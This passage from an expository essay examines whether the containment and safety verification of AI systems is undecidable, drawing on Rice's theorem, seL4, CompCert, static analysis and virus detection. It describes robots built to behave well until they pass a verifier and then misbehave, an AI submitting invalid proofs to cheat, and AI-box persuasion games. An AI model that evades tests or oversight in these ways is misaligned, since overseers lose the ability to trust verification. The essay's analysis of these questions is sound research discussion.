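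In both cases, the new robot has the property exactly when T never halts, so no algorithm can decide the property and no search can confirm it. A search can confirm some semantic properties of ordinary programs, such as "outputs F on some input", but it can't do this for robots, because a robot has a property only if all its possible streams are acceptable.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call their conditions mild. The property must be regular and non-trivial, and a programmer must be able to combine any robot with an idle one in the two ways just described. The robot must also have a universal processor, or be able to hand the simulation to an outside computer that reports back if T halts. The processor condition is not so mild, because it again requires the unlimited memory that HaltHarm needed, although that memory can be in the cloud. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen apply the result to acting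 ethically and acting legally, which they take to be regular, non-trivial properties, and conclude that neither is decidable in general.

### Robots that wait for the verdict

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen argue that verification also fails when the verifier can test the robot as well as read its program. Their interactive verifier reads the whole program, feeds the robot inputs it chooses for a finite time, and then returns "yes" or "no". The verdict must not depend on which inputs it chose. The robot can follow the verifier's progress and receives the verdict.

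Suppose again that an idle robot has the property. We build a robot that idles until a test returns "yes" and then misbehaves. If the verifier returns "yes", the robot misbehaves, so the verdict is wrong. If the verifier returns "no", it must do so in every test, so the robot idles forever and the verdict is wrong again. If an idle robot lacks the property, we instead use a robot that behaves well until it passes the test and then goes idle.

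This proof doesn't use the halting problem, so it applies to any deterministic verifier, even one that could somehow solve the halting problem, and the robot doesn't need a universal processor. However, the proof assumes that the robot learns the verdict, so it doesn't apply if the tester keeps the verdict secret and the robot can't work it out for itself.

*Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, an earlier report by the same pair, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), describes a robot that works out the verdict for itself. In the report, an observer watches one robot send an instruction to another and wants to know whether the instruction is ethical. The observer has a module that takes both robots' programs and any data it needs about their current states and situations, and returns "yes" or "no".

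In their example, the receiving robot faces a dilemma like the trolley problem, and the observer considers it ethical to tell the robot to go left and unethical to tell it to go right. A robot of type A has its own copy of the module. When it meets a robot of some type B, it uses the module to check whether another type B robot in A's position would send an ethical instruction. A sends "go right" if the module returns "yes" and "go left" if it returns "no". This causes no contradiction unless the robot A meets is also of type A. The module's verdict then applies to A's own instruction, and A does the opposite.

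This is the program R from the previous section in the form of a robot, so the verifier again has to fit inside the program it checks. For robots with bounded memory, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann therefore restrict the result to "feasible" modules, which a robot could run within its own limits. To cover larger modules, they have to lift the robot's limits as well. They also require the module to return a definite answer rather than "I don't know".

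They conclude that nobody can build a fully reliable "ethical governor", a device that keeps a robot from acting unethically as it runs. But the module in the proof has to predict the instruction, while a governor might be able to read it before it is sent. They advise limiting the programs that robots may run, or avoiding the need to know such properties. The 2022 report recommends designing AI systems to be correct from the start.

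### Is "contained" a semantic property?

Matthew Fox, a physicist at the University of Colorado, objects to the way Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, he argues that being intelligent, contained or moral may not be a semantic property, in which case Rice's theorem could not be used to determine whether it is decidable.

Fox calls any set of Turing machines a trait, and a trait is syntactic if it is not semantic. If we want an AI system to have several semantic traits at once, the combination is also semantic, so it is undecidable unless every machine has it or none does. Outside those two cases, Rice's theorem applies to any list of desired traits unless at least one of them concerns how the machine works.

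Fox thinks that some of the properties we want AI to have are syntactic. He calls a machine contained if it leaks no classified information, either in its output or while it computes. We can change a contained machine so that it first writes a secret on its tape, erases it, and then carries on as before. The new machine computes the same function, but it is not contained, because anyone watching the tape could read the secret. Containment is therefore syntactic, since two machines that compute the same function can differ in it.

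For morality and intelligence, Fox appeals to speed. An autonomous bus carrying twenty schoolchildren may have less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. In his view, a machine that nearly always deliberates for too long isn't moral, however good its eventual answers are. Likewise, people would have been less impressed by ChatGPT if it had taken a year to reply. Fox conjectures that all intelligent machines keep within some computable time limit, which may depend on the length of the input, and that the same is true of moral and superintelligent machines. Any non-trivial trait that requires such a limit is syntactic, as running in polynomial time is.

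*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues the opposite, that alignment properties are semantic because safety is about what a system does, not its source code. Showing a secret to an onlooker is something a machine does, even if its final output is harmless. If we count the whole record of a machine's actions as its output, Fox's leaking machine no longer computes the same function as the original, so this example is no longer an objection, though his point about speed still is.

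Fox is right that Rice's theorem, as usually worded, does not cover these traits. That doesn't make them decidable, and he does not claim that it does. He tries to prove that a syntactic trait can be undecidable, using the trait "has n states and halts on every input". The proof wrongly assumes that if the trait is decidable for each n, one program decides it for all n. With a fixed tape alphabet there are only finitely many machines with n states, so for each n a table of correct answers decides the trait. His conclusion is still correct, as Gajser's result about polynomial time shows.

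Fox also gives a test for undecidability. The semantic part of a trait consists of the machines with the trait whose equivalents (machines that compute the same function) all have it too. If a trait has a non-empty semantic part and at least one but only finitely many other members, it is undecidable, because finitely many exceptions don't affect whether an algorithm exists. Fox suggests that this test might one day settle whether intelligence and morality are undecidable. But it can't if his conjectures are right, because every machine has equivalents that are too slow for any given time limit, so a trait with a time limit has no semantic part.

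The splicing trick does better because it works even for a syntactic trait such as "contained". The constructed program runs T on input I and then briefly writes a secret on its tape. As long as the run of T itself leaks nothing, this program is contained exactly when T never halts on I, so "contained" is undecidable.

Morality remains undecidable even if a moral machine must respond within n³ + 100 steps, where n is the length of its input. For any machine T and input I, we can build a program that spends part of its time limit running T on I. If T halts during that time, the program does something immoral. Otherwise, it behaves like some fast, moral program. It always responds within the limit. If T halts on I, a long enough input to the program allows enough steps for the simulation to reach that point, so the program is moral exactly when T never halts on I. A procedure that could decide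 whether such programs are moral would therefore solve the halting problem.

Fox also expects the property "contained" to be undecidable, citing five role-playing games in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting him out. Yudkowsky succeeded three times. These results are evidence about gatekeepers and have no bearing on whether an algorithm can decide this property.

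His closing remarks are more helpful. All these results are about a method for judging an arbitrary machine, but he points out that we decide what goes into the programs we build. He adds that this control may be largely theoretical, given how little anyone understands the inner workings of today's most advanced systems.

### The inference in numbered premises

The argument is still in use. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), for example, cites a 2021 result that whether an action will cause harm is undecidable at runtime. With its assumptions written out, the case against containment runs as follows:

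1. To contain a system, one must determine before it runs whether it will do harm.
2. The system might be any program and might receive any input, so the method for determining this must work for all of them.
3. The method must always give a verdict, and the verdict must always be right.
4. There is no limit on the system's time and memory.
5. Whoever applies the method can do no more than an algorithm can.
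6. No algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, with no limit on time and memory, whether the program will do harm.
7. So nobody can contain the system.

The case against verification leaves out premise 1 and concludes that nobody can verify that the system is harmless.

Premise 6 is a theorem, provided that a program can run an arbitrary computation harmlessly and then do harm. Premise 5 rests on the Church-Turing thesis, or on its stronger physical version if the method may use any device. Premises 1 to 4 describe the task and the system, and no theorem establishes them.

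One variant of the argument uses the robots that wait for a verdict or compute it themselves. It keeps premises 2 and 3 but replaces premises 4 and 5 with the premise that the system can obtain the verifier's verdict on itself before it acts.

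## Testing the inference: all programs or one program

Premise 2 of the case against containment assumes that the system might be any program. Most people who worry about a piece of software want to know only whether that one program is safe.

The two questions differ in the order of the phrases "there is" and "for every", which logicians call quantifiers:

- *There is a verifier that is right about every program.* Rice's theorem shows that this is false for any non-trivial semantic property.
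- *For every program, there is a verifier that is right about it.* This is true for any property whatsoever.

Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding any nontrivial property of what programs compute. Citing it as proof that nobody can verify some particular program is a mistake, just as it would be a mistake to conclude that your front door has no key because no master key opens every lock in town.

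The claim about single programs is true only for the trivial reason given earlier, that a verifier that ignores your program and always returns the same answer may happen to be right about it. You need a reason to believe the answer, and the best kind is a proof, which is a finite text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. An algorithm can always check a proof line by line, even when the proof concerns a property that no algorithm can decide.

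### A program that prints "I am not dangerous"

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge made this point against Alfonseca and colleagues after their paper drew wide press coverage. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) describes a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone can predict what it will do, although the argument from the halting problem seems to show that nobody can predict any program. CSER argues that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. It compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet we have a proof of Pythagoras' theorem.

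The example refutes the claim that no program can be verified, but it has little bearing on AI, because a program that prints one sentence is useless. CSER also claims that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle, and that engineers almost never need to ask whether their programs will halt. This is only partly reassuring, because the Goldbach program is a few lines long and nobody knows whether it halts.

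Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection, so they assumed that a superintelligence might run any program as a subroutine. CSER replies that the superintelligence's builders could leave this ability out, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. It adds that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to work out.

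That reply is less convincing now that AI agents routinely write and run their own code. A better reply is that researchers have proved strong safety properties of an operating system's core, even though operating systems run whatever programs their users give them.

### seL4

The kernel, the core of an operating system, has full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can do any amount of damage. seL4 is a very small kernel that researchers in Sydney designed so that they could prove it correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how they did it. They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, a detailed design, written as a prototype in Haskell, and a fast final version in C. They then proved that the design does only what the specification allows, and that the C code does only what the design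 allows. A program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step, but people had to find the proof.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the kernel's first complete version had 8,700 lines of C. The correctness proof covered 7,500 of them and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code verified. Klein and colleagues estimate that the kernel took 2.2 person-years to develop and the proof about 20, including 9 spent on general tools and libraries. They expect that a team using the same methods could verify a similar new kernel in 6 person-years.

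Before the team began verifying the C code in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in it. Verification found another 144. Most were slips, such as typos, but many of the slips verification found could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the hardware returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, but the code checked for a null value.

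seL4's website reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009, despite more than 15 years of testing and use. This is the project's own account, but it includes an informative comparison. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel.

The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them. The team assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets don't leak ignores timing, so it doesn't rule out that one program could be used to extract another's secrets by measuring how long things take. The team also has to trust Isabelle/HOL and the consistency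 of its logic, though it considers these much less likely to cause problems.

seL4 bears directly on the argument from arbitrary subroutines. The team proved that, in a correctly configured system, no application running on seL4 can modify data without authorisation. The proof holds for every application, including HaltHarm and programs that nobody has written yet. It doesn't predict what any of them will try to do. A system can therefore run arbitrary programs and still have safety properties that people can prove.

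### CompCert

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the processor. A faulty compiler can therefore break a program that its author had proved correct. CompCert is a compiler for C with a proof that the translated program behaves as the source code allows. Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016), in *CompCert*, report that the proof is 100,000 lines long in the proof assistant Coq and took 6 person-years. The compiler translates the program in 20 passes, through 11 intermediate languages. The team proved 15 of the passes correct separately and then combined the proofs.

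A team quoted on the seL4 website tested C compilers with Csmith, a generator of random C programs. As of early 2011, CompCert was the only one in which they could not find wrong translations, though they had spent about six CPU-years testing it. John Regehr, a computer scientist who tests compilers, later ran two batches of a million random programs through CompCert and found no wrong translations. The popular compilers GCC and Clang did almost as well with their optimisers off, and GCC made the only error. Regehr expects that both would have failed a few times with their optimisers on. CompCert does optimise, and Leroy and colleagues report that on two families of processors its output runs at least twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised output.

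The proof does not cover the preprocessor that prepares the source code, or the assembler and linker that produce the final file. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) identify other places where errors could get in, including the formal models of C and of the processor's language, which might not match the real ones, and some of the techniques CompCert uses to call outside algorithms.

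### Who has to write the proof?

In both projects, finding the proofs took years of skilled work. An AI system could do much of this work, and nobody would have to trust the system, because the checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. If the AI produces an invalid proof, whether by mistake or in an attempt to cheat, a sound checker rejects it.

People would still have to get the specification right. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that the output is always in order. A program that always returns the empty list meets this specification, and the proof is one line long. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. This omission is easy to notice for sorting, but we don't yet have a specification of "does not harm anyone" to correct.

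### Languages in which every program halts

A programmer can also choose a language that guarantees some property for every program in it, such as halting. The simplest languages in which all programs halt allow only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin. Richer ones also let a function call itself if each call is on a smaller input, so the calls must eventually stop. The seL4 team placed similar restrictions on its Haskell prototype and proved that all its functions terminate.

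These languages have a price, which the diagonal argument makes precise. Suppose that p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on is a computable list of all the programs in such a language that turn a number into a number. Define

d(n) = pₙ(n) + 1.

We can compute d by finding the nth program, running it on n and adding 1. This always halts because pₙ always halts. But d differs from every program pₙ on the list, because it gives a different output on input n. So no program in the language computes d, and every such language leaves out some functions that a computer can compute in finite time. One of these is an interpreter, a program that can run any program in the language, because we could use it to write d in the language.

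A halting guarantee also doesn't make other properties decidable. The earlier reduction from the halting problem showed that no algorithm can decide, for every always-halting program, whether it ever outputs the forbidden string F. Programmers in these languages still have to prove that their programs are safe, but they don't have to prove separately that the programs halt.

### AI from proven parts

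In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose building AI in this way. They published a longer version in *Scientific Reports* as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). The new title overstates what their argument shows, and they concede in both versions that decidability "is not a solution for the alignment problem".

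Melo and colleagues assume that a judge already exists, a program J(i, o) that returns "true" if o is an acceptable output for input i. A model is aligned if J returns "true" for its output on every input. They then show that no verifier can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, using a version of the program R and a reduction from the halting problem. They acknowledge that they are restating established theorems.

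Under their proposal, developers would start from a finite set of models and operations that they have proved to have the desired property, and would combine them only in ways that preserve it. This produces an infinite family of systems without requiring developers to judge arbitrary models. The steps for building each system also serve as a proof that it is aligned.

Their main example is a feed-forward neural network, in which data passes once through a fixed series of layers. Each layer does additions and multiplications and applies a simple non-linear function, so the network always halts. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and we could in principle run the network on all of them and let J judge each output. Alignment is then decidable, though Melo and colleagues accept that this is not practical. They suggest putting a filter on the output instead:

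```
program Filtered(i):
    o = M(i)
    if J(i, o) = true then
        return o
    else
        return a default output that J approves
```

If the model M always halts, Filtered is aligned. The proof doesn't depend on how M works, so it covers every halting model. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the filter changes M's behaviour without having to determine whether M was already aligned.

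The guarantee breaks down when an AI agent calls a model over and over in a loop, because the loop may never end, and the judge has only approved single outputs. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also propose giving the system a utility function

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with running time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter does guarantee halting. The utility function guarantees it only if the system really maximises U, and whether a system really pursues the objective its designers gave it is the very question that Melo and colleagues set out to answer.

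Melo and colleagues also claim that once a system is sure to halt, its other properties become decidable. As we have seen, this is false in general. It is true in their example because the inputs have a fixed length, but there are still far too many inputs to check. A prompt of 1,000 words or word fragments, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about 10^4,700 forms. Their own example of a tractable number of states is 2^80, or roughly 10^24.

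The proposal also depends on somebody proving that the parts are aligned. Melo and colleagues show that additions and multiplications halt, but they don't supply a stock of useful parts proved to be aligned. Calling an addition aligned makes little sense, because J evaluates the outputs of whole models. Judging by seL4, even a small stock of proved parts might take a lot of work.

### Does putting safe parts together keep them safe?

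If two programs always halt, so does the program that runs one and then the other. But many safety properties can be lost when programs are combined. If "ab" is a forbidden string, a program that prints "a" and a program that prints "b" are both harmless, but running them in turn prints "ab". An agent that may transfer at most £100 at a time can still empty a bank account if it runs in a loop.

CompCert's proofs fit together because each one shows that a compiler pass preserves the behaviour of the program it receives. If every pass preserves behaviour, then so does the whole chain.

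Even CompCert's proof didn't cover every way of compiling a program. Large C programs consist of several files, which programmers often compile one at a time and then link. Researchers extending the proof to this case found a bug in CompCert 2.4. In their example, one file sets a variable to 1, then sets it to 0 through a pointer defined in the other file, and prints the variable added to itself. The right answer is 0, but the compiled program printed 2, because one of the compiler's analyses was not correct for linked files. The developers have since fixed the bug. A team that wants to build safe AI from safe parts would likewise need a proof for each way of combining them.

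### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* argues, against Melo and colleagues, that a proof about one program may be worthless once the program has modified itself. It accepts that checking one fixed, finite system is decidable, though sometimes infeasible. But a system that rewrites itself might become any of infinitely many finite systems. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every property expressible in a standard logical language, whether all finite systems have it. Trakhtenbrot's proof translates any machine into a formula that some finite structure satisfies exactly when the machine halts.

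This is the same quantifier mistake. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that determines, for every formula, whether it is true in all finite structures. People can still prove that some formulas are true in all of them. For example, every finite queue has a last person.

The paper also applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. Let Φ be the rule that turns each version of a system into the next. Suppose Φ preserves a safety property for some programs but not others, and treats programs that compute the same function alike. Then, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether Φ will preserve the property. The paper concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing what it computes.

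That doesn't follow, because designers can choose Φ. Suppose Φ always wraps the new version in a filter that replaces F with a harmless output. The system can then keep changing its behaviour for ever, and no later version will output F. The designers must make sure the system can't rewrite Φ, though. Without such a safeguard, somebody has to prove each new version safe, as the seL4 team does whenever it changes the kernel. Klein and colleagues report that small optimisations that took about a day to write took two or three days to verify.

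### True facts that nobody can prove in a given theory

A program may be safe even though a given theory can't prove it. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent theory with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that an algorithm can list, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. A similar result holds for programs. Let T be such a theory, and suppose that it is sound, meaning that everything it proves about programs is true. If T could prove every true statement of the form "p never outputs F", then an algorithm could semi-decide that property by searching through T's proofs, which is impossible. So some program never outputs F although T can't prove it.

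The recursion theorem gives an example:

```
program U(x):
    u = the text of U
    go through all the proofs in T, one after another
    if one of them proves "u never outputs F" then
        output F
```

If T proved that U never outputs F, U would find the proof and output F, so T would have proved something false. Since T is sound, there is no such proof, and U searches forever without outputting anything. This argument that U is harmless assumes that T is sound, which T cannot prove about itself. A stronger theory can prove that U is harmless, but it has its own version of U, which it cannot prove harmless.

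*The Unverifiability of AGI Alignment* concludes that a verifier working in a fixed theory must either miss some safe systems or certify some unsafe ones. This is correct, but it need not be a problem for a builder, who can replace U with a different program. For example, a program that loops forever computes the same nowhere-defined function as U, and T can easily prove it harmless. A similar replacement exists for any program that never outputs F. If we add a filter that replaces F with something else, the filter never changes the output, so the program still computes the same function, and T can now prove that it never outputs F.

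For other properties there may be no such replacement. If we apply the diagonal argument to the programs that T can prove always halt, we get a function d. Some program computes d and always halts, but T can't prove that this program, or any other program that computes d, always halts.

### Programs from someone else

CSER's reply works best for people who write their own programs. An app store or an antivirus company has to judge programs written by others, including people who have studied its methods. If it uses a fixed algorithm that always returns "yes" or "no", the proof of Rice's theorem shows that an adversary can in principle construct a program that the algorithm gets wrong.

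The recipient can respond by requiring the supplier of a program to prove that it is safe, and by running only programs whose proofs pass a checker. This scheme is called proof-carrying code. The adversary gains nothing by writing a program that is hard to analyse, because then he can't prove that it is safe either. He can still look for harm that the specification doesn't forbid, or for a false assumption about the hardware. The recipient also has to reject safe programs that come without a proof, and nearly all software today comes without one.

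### Trained networks

The most capable AI systems fall between a program that engineers wrote to be provable and a program chosen to defeat a verifier. Their developers adjust billions of numbers in a neural network until it does well on training data, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the result comes with no proof.

Some people on internet forums about AI have argued that Rice's theorem makes alignment impossible with current methods. They say that nobody can interpret the numbers in a trained network, and that by the theorem nobody can prove anything non-trivial about an arbitrary program. They add that programmers can produce provably correct software only if they aim for correctness from the start, whereas training rewards good performance on examples. They conclude that nobody can train a network first and then prove it safe.

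Others have answered that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single trained network, however it was made. They also point out that a network may be aligned even if nobody can prove it, and that there are many degrees of assurance between a formal proof and mere hope.

Defenders of the argument reply that a proof about one network isn't enough. A laboratory needs a method that examines every network its research produces and accepts only the safe ones, and they consider this practically the same as judging arbitrary programs. But the laboratory's method may reject any network it can't decide about, while Rice's theorem concerns methods that must always give the right answer. The networks that training produces are also a narrow selection of all possible programs.

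The proof of Rice's theorem uses programs that run an arbitrary computation and then misbehave if it halts. *The hard problem of hard alignment* describes a language model of this kind. It simulates a Turing machine, writes a harmless sentence about each step, and advocates violence if the machine halts. A perfect test for whether language models can ever advocate violence would therefore solve the halting problem. But someone has to design this model for the purpose, and the essay calls it nontrivial to get the same behaviour by modifying an existing language model. The result shows that no test works for all possible language models, but leaves open whether one could work for the models that training produces.

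The remaining part of the forum argument is a serious point about engineering, which would hold even if Rice's theorem were false. The seL4 team designed its kernel around the proof from the beginning and still needed years to verify fewer than 10,000 lines. Nobody designs a large language model's billions of numbers to make a proof easy, and proving even modest facts about much smaller networks can take an impractical amount of computation. We also lack a precise statement of what to prove, because no one has formally defined harm for a system that can talk to anyone about anything.

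## Testing the inference: exact or cautious verdicts

Premise 3 of the case against containment requires a method that always gives a verdict and is never wrong. People who check software professionally rarely demand such a method. They accept a tool that sometimes returns "unknown" or makes occasional mistakes, and they want to know how much less useful this makes the tool.

### Soundness, completeness and halting

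A verifier is sound if it never passes a program that lacks the property, and complete if it passes every program that has it. A verifier that was sound, complete and certain to halt would decide the property, so by Rice's theorem none exists for a non-trivial semantic property. A common slogan adds that you can have any two of the three. For the property "outputs F on some input", where F is the forbidden string from earlier, the slogan is correct:

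- To get soundness and halting, run the program for a million steps on each of a thousand inputs, and pass it only if F appears.
- To get completeness and halting, pass every program except those that contain no output instruction.
- To get soundness and completeness, use the earlier search for F, which passes a program when F appears and runs for ever if it never does.

For the opposite property, "never outputs F", a verifier that passes every program unless F turns up in testing is complete and always halts, but it lets some dangerous programs through. A verifier that passes only programs with no output instruction is sound and always halts, but it rejects nearly all useful programs. No verifier for this property is both sound and complete, even if it may run forever, because such a verifier would make the property semi-decidable, which the Rice–Shapiro theorem rules out. For the same reason,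 no verifier for "halts on every input" is both sound and complete.

Most safety requirements resemble "never outputs F". Even with extra time, a checker for such requirements must reject some safe programs or pass some dangerous ones.

There is also no best verifier. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) shows this for halting testers that return "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and are never wrong when they return "yes" or "no". A tester can be improved by adding an exception for a case it can't settle, but, as with the patched verifier V′ earlier, the new version has an unsettled case of its own, and this repeats without end. Every tester therefore leaves infinitely many cases unsettled, although for each case there is a tester that settles it.

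Valmari describes a cautious tester that simulates a program for up to 9^(9^n) steps, where n is the combined length of the program and its input. It returns "yes" if the program stops, "no" if the program returns to an earlier configuration and so must loop forever, and "I don't know" otherwise. For a combined length of two characters, the limit is about 2 × 10^77 steps. Nobody could run this tester, but it shows that undecidability alone doesn't keep a cautious verifier from settling every case that would matter within the life of the universe.

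### Abstract interpretation

Practical tools need a way to be cautious that takes less computation. Many use abstract interpretation, a theory that the computer scientists Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The tool works through the program once with descriptions of sets of values, such as "between 0 and 10", instead of running it on one input at a time. At every step, the description must cover all the values that could occur. It may also cover values that never occur, and these are the source of false alarms.

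Suppose that x is a number between 0 and 10, and we want to know whether this program could ever divide by zero:

```
program P(x):
    y = x
    d = x - y
    return 100 / (d + 1)
```

The simplest tool keeps only an interval for each variable. It records that x and y each lie in [0, 10]. To subtract one interval from another, it takes the lowest possible result, 0 − 10, and the highest, 10 − 0, so it puts d in [−10, 10]. It would get the same result for x − x, because an interval doesn't record that both numbers are the same. The divisor d + 1 then lies in [−9, 11], which contains zero, so the tool raises an alarm.

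The alarm is false, since d is always 0. A tool that also tracks relations between variables removes it:

| Quantity | Real value | Intervals only | Intervals and relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | same as x | [0, 10] | [0, 10], and y = x |
| d | 0 | [−10, 10] | 0 |
| d + 1 | 1 | [−9, 11] | 1 |
| Verdict | safe | alarm | safe |

Tracking relations between variables takes a lot of computation. A program with 10,000 variables has about 50 million pairs, so someone has to choose which relations are worth tracking.

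Loops are harder to analyze. If a program starts with n = 0 and keeps adding 1, the interval for n grows from [0, 0] to [0, 1] to [0, 2] and never settles. A technique called widening replaces a bound that keeps growing with infinity, so the interval becomes [0, ∞). One more pass confirms that this interval covers every value n can take in the loop. With widening, the tool always halts, but it may raise a false alarm about n becoming too large.

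No refinement removes every false alarm. The program Q from the proof of Rice's theorem runs a machine M and then does something forbidden. A sound tool that always halts has to raise an alarm about Q unless it can establish that M runs for ever. For some machines that run for ever, it can't establish this, so it raises a false alarm. But engineers only need a tool that raises no false alarms on the program they are about to install in an aircraft.

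### Airbus flight-control software

The École Normale Supérieure (ENS) in Paris developed Astrée, an analyser for C programs, on this principle. It looks for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or computing a number too large for the memory set aside for it. The second kind of error led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket. According to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, Astrée signals all possible errors and occasionally some that can't happen, and it first produced no false alarms on the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340.

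AbsInt, the company that sells Astrée, dates this kind of result to 2003, when Astrée analysed 132,000 lines of C in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC with 300 megabytes of memory. Cousot (2007) puts the A380's primary flight-control program at a million lines, and the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reports that Astrée analysed the A380's fly-by-wire code in 14 hours with no false alarms. The seL4 proof took far more work for a much smaller program, but it also established far more, since software with no run-time errors can still behave wrongly, for example by turning an aircraft left when the pilot steers right.

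Reaching zero false alarms took work. Souyris and Delmas, two Airbus engineers, explain in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that the first run produces a small number of false alarms, which they then have to eliminate with a more finely tuned analysis. Because control programs resemble one another, Astrée's developers could also build in special methods for the calculations common in such software, including digital filters.

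Results are worse for less familiar kinds of programs. *INS*, a summary of projects funded by the French National Research Agency (ANR), describes a version of Astrée for software that runs several tasks concurrently. After four years of work, this version could analyse all of a 1.6-million-line program supplied by Airbus, but it raised many alarms.

### A competition for verifiers

Every year, researchers enter their automatic verifiers in the Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP). Beyer and Strejček (2026) report in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* that the organisers assembled 36,402 C tasks for the 2026 competition. Each task consists of a program, a property and the known correct answer. The properties include halting, never calling a given function, and never computing a number too large to store. A verifier has 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes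 of memory for each task. For many tasks it must also produce a witness, which is evidence that another program can use to check the verdict.

These are the results of the three verifiers with the highest overall scores:

| Verifier | Solved | Right, but witness unconfirmed | False alarms | Wrong proofs | No usable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 16,550 | 736 | 7 | 3 | 19,106 |
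| CPAchecker | 21,632 | 930 | 4 | 0 | 13,836 |
| Symbiotic | 16,158 | 347 | 2 | 3 | 19,892 |

A wrong proof means that the verifier passed a program that lacks the property. The last column is 36,402 minus the other columns. It includes "unknown" verdicts and runs that hit the time or memory limit. CPAchecker solved the most tasks but came second, because the scoring gives equal weight to categories of very different sizes.

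UAutomizer was wrong in about one verdict in 1,700 and CPAchecker in about one in 5,600, but each left a large share of the tasks unsettled. The scoring encourages this caution. A verifier gets 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for finding a real error, but loses 32 for a wrong proof and 16 for a false alarm. In one SV-COMP (2026) category, 3,154 of the 6,232 programs violate the property. A verifier that passed every program would score −94,772 at best, and one that always returned "unknown" would score 0. The best competitor scored 8,412 out of a possible 9,310.

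The error rates may be lower than they would be on other software. In a training phase before the competition, the organisers run the verifiers on the tasks and show the teams the results, so the teams can fix bugs. The tasks are also not a random sample of software. Still, although the properties are undecidable in general, the tools gave the right answer for tens of thousands of programs without a person writing a proof for any of them.

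### Virus detection

Computer viruses gave the argument from undecidability its first practical test, because a virus writer, unlike Airbus, wants the verifier to fail.

Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, defined a virus in the mid-1980s as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. He proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it is a virus. Suppose that Detect is such an algorithm, and consider this program:

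```
program C:
    if Detect(text of C) = "virus" then
        stop
    else
        copy C into another program
```

If Detect returns "virus", C never infects anything, so it isn't a virus. If Detect returns anything else, C spreads. C is the program R from the second proof of Rice's theorem, with infection as the property.

Cohen's proof produces a different virus for each detector, so a company can respond by adding that virus to its detector's list. David Chess and Steve White, researchers at IBM, closed this gap in 2000 in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*. They described a single virus that no algorithm detects without error. It carries a subroutine s, and whenever it spreads it puts a randomly chosen program in place of s:

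```
program W with subroutine s:
    if s(text of this program) = "infected" then
        stop
    else
        copy W into another program, with a new random s
```

For any detector A, the virus W can take a form that calls A as a subroutine. If A reports this form as infected, the program stops and harms nobody. Otherwise, it spreads. Chess and White then relaxed the requirement to let a detector mistake some other virus for W, but this doesn't help, because the program that A wrongly reports carries no virus at all.

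W is an infinite family of programs, and each detector fails on a different member. This is consistent with Valmari's argument that no single case defeats every detector.

A company that accepts false alarms can easily detect W by flagging every program that has W's form, whatever its subroutine. This detector will catch every working copy, and its only false alarms will be copies whose subroutine makes them stop, which nobody wants to keep. Chess and White's proof therefore rules out an exact detector for W but not a sound one that is good enough in practice.

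Real detectors make both kinds of error. The oldest method searches files for strings of bytes taken from known viruses, and it misses any virus that nobody has analysed yet. Other methods run a suspicious program for a short time in an isolated environment, or look for behaviour typical of viruses, and sometimes flag harmless programs as viruses. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software caused it to flag part of Windows XP as a virus, which disabled computers in many companies and hospitals. Antivirus companies keep issuing updates, and each one settles some cases but leaves infinitely many unsettled, as in Valmari's sequence of testers.

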